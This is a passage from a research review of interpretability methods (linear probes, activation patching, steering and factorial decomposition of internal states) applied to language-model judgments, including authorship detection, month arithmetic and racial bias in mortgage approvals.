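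A model could pass this test by scoring the altered applicant and reporting the difference. Plunkett and colleagues raise this possibility about an earlier study by Binder and colleagues, in which fine-tuned models predicted their own outputs better than other models could. Such predictions would still help a lender, but they wouldn't show that the model can describe its rule. The researcher should therefore also ask how much high income adds on average among applicants with good histories and among those with bad ones, because the model can't answer either question by scoring a single imagined applicant.

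A second model should attempt the same predictions, as observers did in the experiments with homes and films. If it is equally accurate, the first model may only be using general knowledge about lending. Fine-tuning a model on random interactions, as Plunkett and colleagues did with random weights, would be a stricter control.

The test also needs many applicants because the measured interactions will be noisy. With four runs per case, the noise in the loan judge's measured interaction for a single applicant has a standard deviation of 5 points. A simulated judge that knows its own rule exactly, like the simulated respondents in the school study, would show the highest possible score.

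## Measuring cue use inside the model

A model's prediction of its own scores is another output to check, and researchers studying human judges have little evidence besides such outputs. The radiologists who reported more features after reading a history of illness may have seen the film differently, or seen it the same way and marked it differently. Researchers can't tell which from their answers. If a language model's developer has published its weights, a researcher can record every number the model computes while producing an answer, change some of them and let the computation continue. The researcher can then test separately whether the model encodes a cue and whether it uses that cue in its answer.

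### Reading and changing internal states

A language model processes a prompt in a few dozen layers. At each layer, every token has an internal state, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. A token's state can depend on the states of earlier tokens but not later ones. The model computes its answer from the last token's state after the final layer.

A linear probe is a regression that predicts a property from these states. To find out whether a model encodes missed payments, a researcher records the states for many loan files, fits a weighted sum that predicts which files mention a missed payment, and tests it on new files. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in a form that is easy to extract. But the researcher fitted the probe's weights, so the model may not use that information in its answer. The layer where the probe predicts best is also a poor guide to where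 the model uses the cue. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that this layer tends to be early and close to the cue's tokens, wherever the model uses the cue.

Activation patching tests whether the model uses a cue. The researcher runs the model on a file with a missed payment and on the same file without one, copies an internal state from the first run into the second, and lets the second run finish. If the score falls, the copied state carried some of the missed payment's effect. In a related method, steering, the researcher adds a chosen vector to the state.

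### Encoding and readout

Laubrock splits the judge's side of Brunswik's diagram into two lenses in series. In the first, the model encodes the cues in its internal states, and in the second, it uses those states to produce an answer. He studied six base models, which have had only their initial training on text, and their post-trained versions, which developers trained further to act as assistants. The models, which have 4 to 12 billion parameters, judged whether German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries came from a human or an AI.

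Probes recovered authorship well, with a median sensitivity corresponding to an AUC of about 0.83 for the chats and at least 0.97 for the other two kinds of text. The AUC for the models' own answers was often near or below 0.5, the value for guessing.

Laubrock applied the lens model equation to 300 chat messages to find out which cues the models' answers followed. The cues were 34 text properties, such as word length. R_e was 0.56 before cross-validation and 0.40 after. The table gives the cross-validated G and the AUC of the answers for five post-trained models.

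| Model | G | AUC of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.49 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.58 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.61 | 0.29 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, after its first stage of post-training | −0.57 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 2 7B, after its first stage of post-training | +0.37 | 0.61 |

A negative G means that the weighted sum of cues describing the answers tends to rise as the one describing the truth falls. With uncorrelated cues, this happens only if at least one weight has the wrong sign, not just the wrong size. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, adjectives and nouns as signs of AI, but in these chats the human messages had more long words and adjectives. Reversing Gemma 3 12B's ranking would raise its AUC from 0.28 to 0.72.

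Laubrock defines C but reports no value for it, so the analysis can't show whether the answers also reflected valid patterns not captured by the weighted sum, such as interactions between text properties.

A classifier that used only word frequencies did at least as well as the typical probe, so the probes may have found ordinary stylistic cues that the models had not yet combined into a judgment. The gap between probes and answers therefore doesn't mean that the models had identified who wrote each text. The meaning of those cues also changes with the genre. AI texts were less formal than human ones among the chats and newspaper segments, but more formal among the textbook summaries. To use formality well in all three genres, a judge would have to use it configurally, with a weight whose sign depends on the genre, because a fixed weight would have the wrong sign in some of them.

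Patching gives better evidence about readout. Laubrock had the base version of Apertus and the version after its first stage of post-training judge textbook summaries, and swapped their states halfway through the network.

| States taken from the other version | AUC of the base version | AUC of the post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Those of the text | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Those of the question after the text | 0.38 | 0.61 |

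At this depth, only the question's states carried the difference between the versions. In earlier layers, the text's states carried part of the difference in Apertus but none in OLMo 2, so post-training sometimes also changed how the model encoded the text.

Laubrock also changed the readout deliberately. He trained the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 authorship judgments of news articles. The AUC on the newspaper segments was about 0.94 with correct labels, compared with 0.48 with random labels. On the chats, the correct labels lowered the AUC to 0.34, although probes still separated the chats about as well as before. The model's answers to individual chats correlated with a probe for news authorship that Laubrock had fitted in the base model (a rank correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.04 after random labels). The model had learned to read out cues that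 are valid for news but misleading for chats.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about misleading cues in multiple-choice questions, such as a suggested answer. The components that follow these cues already exist after initial training, and post-training changes when and how strongly the model uses them. The gap between probes and answers also appears in large models. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tested eight models of up to 72 billion parameters on causal questions whose correct answers contradict common sense. Probes did better as the models grew, but the models' yes-or-no answers stayed between 35 and 53 percent correct.

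### When a probe appears to find a combination

Laubrock's second judgment requires an interaction. To judge "The city of Bokaro is not in China", a model has to determine whether the city and country match, then reverse the verdict because of the "not". Across plain and negated statements, the correct verdict is an exclusive-or of match and negation.

Probes perfectly separated true from false negated statements in every base model, but the Apertus base model's answers tended to rank the false ones higher (an AUC of 0.27). After post-training, its answers also separated them perfectly. Laubrock infers that the base model had already combined the fact with the negation but did not use the result, but the probe doesn't establish that. Among negated statements, the true ones are those in which city and country don't match, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the mismatch and ignoring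 the "not".

Fitting a probe on plain statements and applying it to negated ones is a fairer test, because the same direction in the states then has to represent "true" for both. This probe's AUC was 0.16 in the Apertus base model, as expected if the state encoded the match but not the negation, and 0.98 after post-training. Similarly, to show that a model encodes an interaction between income and history in loan judgments, a probe has to work for applicants with good and bad histories alike.

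### Analysis of variance on internal states

A factorial design can separate the additive and configural parts of an internal state, as it can for a score. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) split states into effects of position and context, much like a two-way analysis of variance. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) tested whether the effects of task and token add up or interact. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used three cues and also tested whether the answer depends on each part.

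In one of their prompts, a conference runs between January 13 and March 13, which is the same time as between May 13 and a month that the model has to supply (July). Arora and colleagues presented all 1,728 combinations of the three given months, A, B and C, with ten variations of the name, event and date. They then split the last token's state at each layer:

state = mean + h_A + h_B + h_C + h_AB + h_BC + h_CA + h_ABC

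The terms are the same averages and differences as for the loan judge, but each is now a vector. The experiment covered seven base models with 3 to 24 billion parameters and included similar prompts about hours, weekdays and musical notes.

These tasks have correct answers, so they differ from the judgments that lenders or teachers make. The correct rule is also extremely configural. Knowing any two of the months leaves all twelve answers equally likely, so only the three-way interaction can identify the right one. A model that solves the task must contain interactions, and the experiment is designed to find where they arise and which matter.

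Arora and colleagues plot each interaction's share of the variance by layer but do not list the values. The shares of the four interactions and the three separate month effects add up to one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of the A–B interaction peaked at layer 15 and fell around layers 17 and 18, as the three-way share rose sharply. The researchers subtracted each term from the state to test whether the model depended on it.

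| Interaction | What it mainly reflects | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | The gap between the first two months | Accuracy falls most around layers 15 to 17 |
| B and C, or C and A | The other two gaps | Little change at any layer |
| A, B and C | The correct answer, from about layer 18 | Accuracy falls sharply after layer 17 |

The B–C and C–A interactions were as orderly as the A–B interaction through much of the network, but the answer hardly depended on them. Similar patterns appeared faintly even when a prompt only listed three months. An interaction inside a model can therefore be a by-product of related words appearing together.

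The interactions that mattered formed a chain. When Arora and colleagues removed the A–B term at layer 15, the three-way term did not rise as usual at layer 18. Steering confirmed that the content of the terms also mattered. Replacing the average vector for one gap with the vector for a gap four months longer moved the answer towards the month four places later. Replacement worked best around layers 15 to 17 for gap vectors and from layer 18 for answer vectors.

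As in any full factorial design, the number of prompts multiplies with each added cue, so the method could cover three or four facts in a loan file but not twenty.

### Equal approval rates and an internal signal of race

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications to the post-trained Gemma 3 12B. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or white Americans. The model approved 27.13 percent of the applications with Black names and 27.27 percent of those with white names. Only 22 of the 1,500 pairs received different decisions, so these similar averages could hide few opposite effects on different applicants, unlike those in the hiring experiment. There was also no significant gap at any credit score level.

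The average difference between the two groups' internal states grew from near zero in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann describe this growth as amplification. However, states tend to get longer with depth, and the difference was about 1 percent of the state's length at both layer 24 and layer 46, so between those layers it grew roughly in proportion to the state itself.

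They then added multiples of this difference to the model's states for 32 approved applicants with white names. At layers 18 to 24, adding 40 times the average difference turned almost all the approvals into denials. Pushing the states for denied applicants with Black names in the opposite direction produced few approvals. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering worked best on applicants with Black names instead, and in Llama 3.1 8B it disrupted the answers too much to be informative.

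This is evidence that the model's decision can depend on the part of the state that separates the names, but it is weak evidence about how the names affect decisions in ordinary use. At 40 times its natural size, the added vector is about 40 percent as large as the state itself. At its natural size, it changed almost no decisions. Vectors from pairs of names within the same racial group had much less effect, but they were also much shorter, so the comparison partly reflects the difference in length. Laubrock compared each direction with random ones of equal length in his own steering tests, and the same control would help here. A lender auditing this model could report that race had close to no weight in these decisions, and separately that an unusual prompt or further training might give it some weight.

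### Linking an internal interaction to the answer

A model can produce a configural answer from an additive internal state, or an additive answer from configural states. Suppose a network adds income and history, each coded +1 or −1, and passes the sum to two units. Unit 1 outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Unit 2 does the same with the sign of the sum reversed.

| Quantity | Both strengths | One strength | Neither | Form |
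|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income + history | 2 | 0 | −2 | Additive |
| Unit 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Configural |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Configural |
| Unit 1 − Unit 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | Additive |

If the answer uses only Unit 1, an additive state has led to a configural judgment. If it uses the difference between the units, their interactions cancel. Hoffman's caution about equations fitted to judgments therefore also applies to a description of a single layer.

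An experiment could connect the two levels by combining Arora and colleagues' method with the factorial loan design. Suppose high income adds 3 to a model's log-odds of approval when the history is good and 1 when it is bad. The researcher would present every combination of the cues in many loan files and use half the files to estimate the income–history interaction vector at each layer. In the other half, they would remove that vector from the model's state, let the model finish, and measure the two income effects again.

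Removing that vector should change both effects to 2 if the whole interaction passes through it, leaving the average effect of income unchanged. Effects of 2.5 and 1.5 would suggest that half of the interaction passes through it. Adding the vector a second time should push the effects further apart, to 4 and 0 if the later layers respond in proportion. Removing a random vector of the same length, or the vector for income and employment, should leave the effects at 3 and 1.

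The researcher would need to repeat the test at every layer. Removing the vector at too early a layer may have no effect, either because the model hasn't yet combined the cues or because later layers rebuild the interaction from other tokens. None of the three main studies ran this test on a judgment. The test also requires access to the model's weights, so only the developers could run it on Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had the largest interactions in *What Counts as Evidence?*
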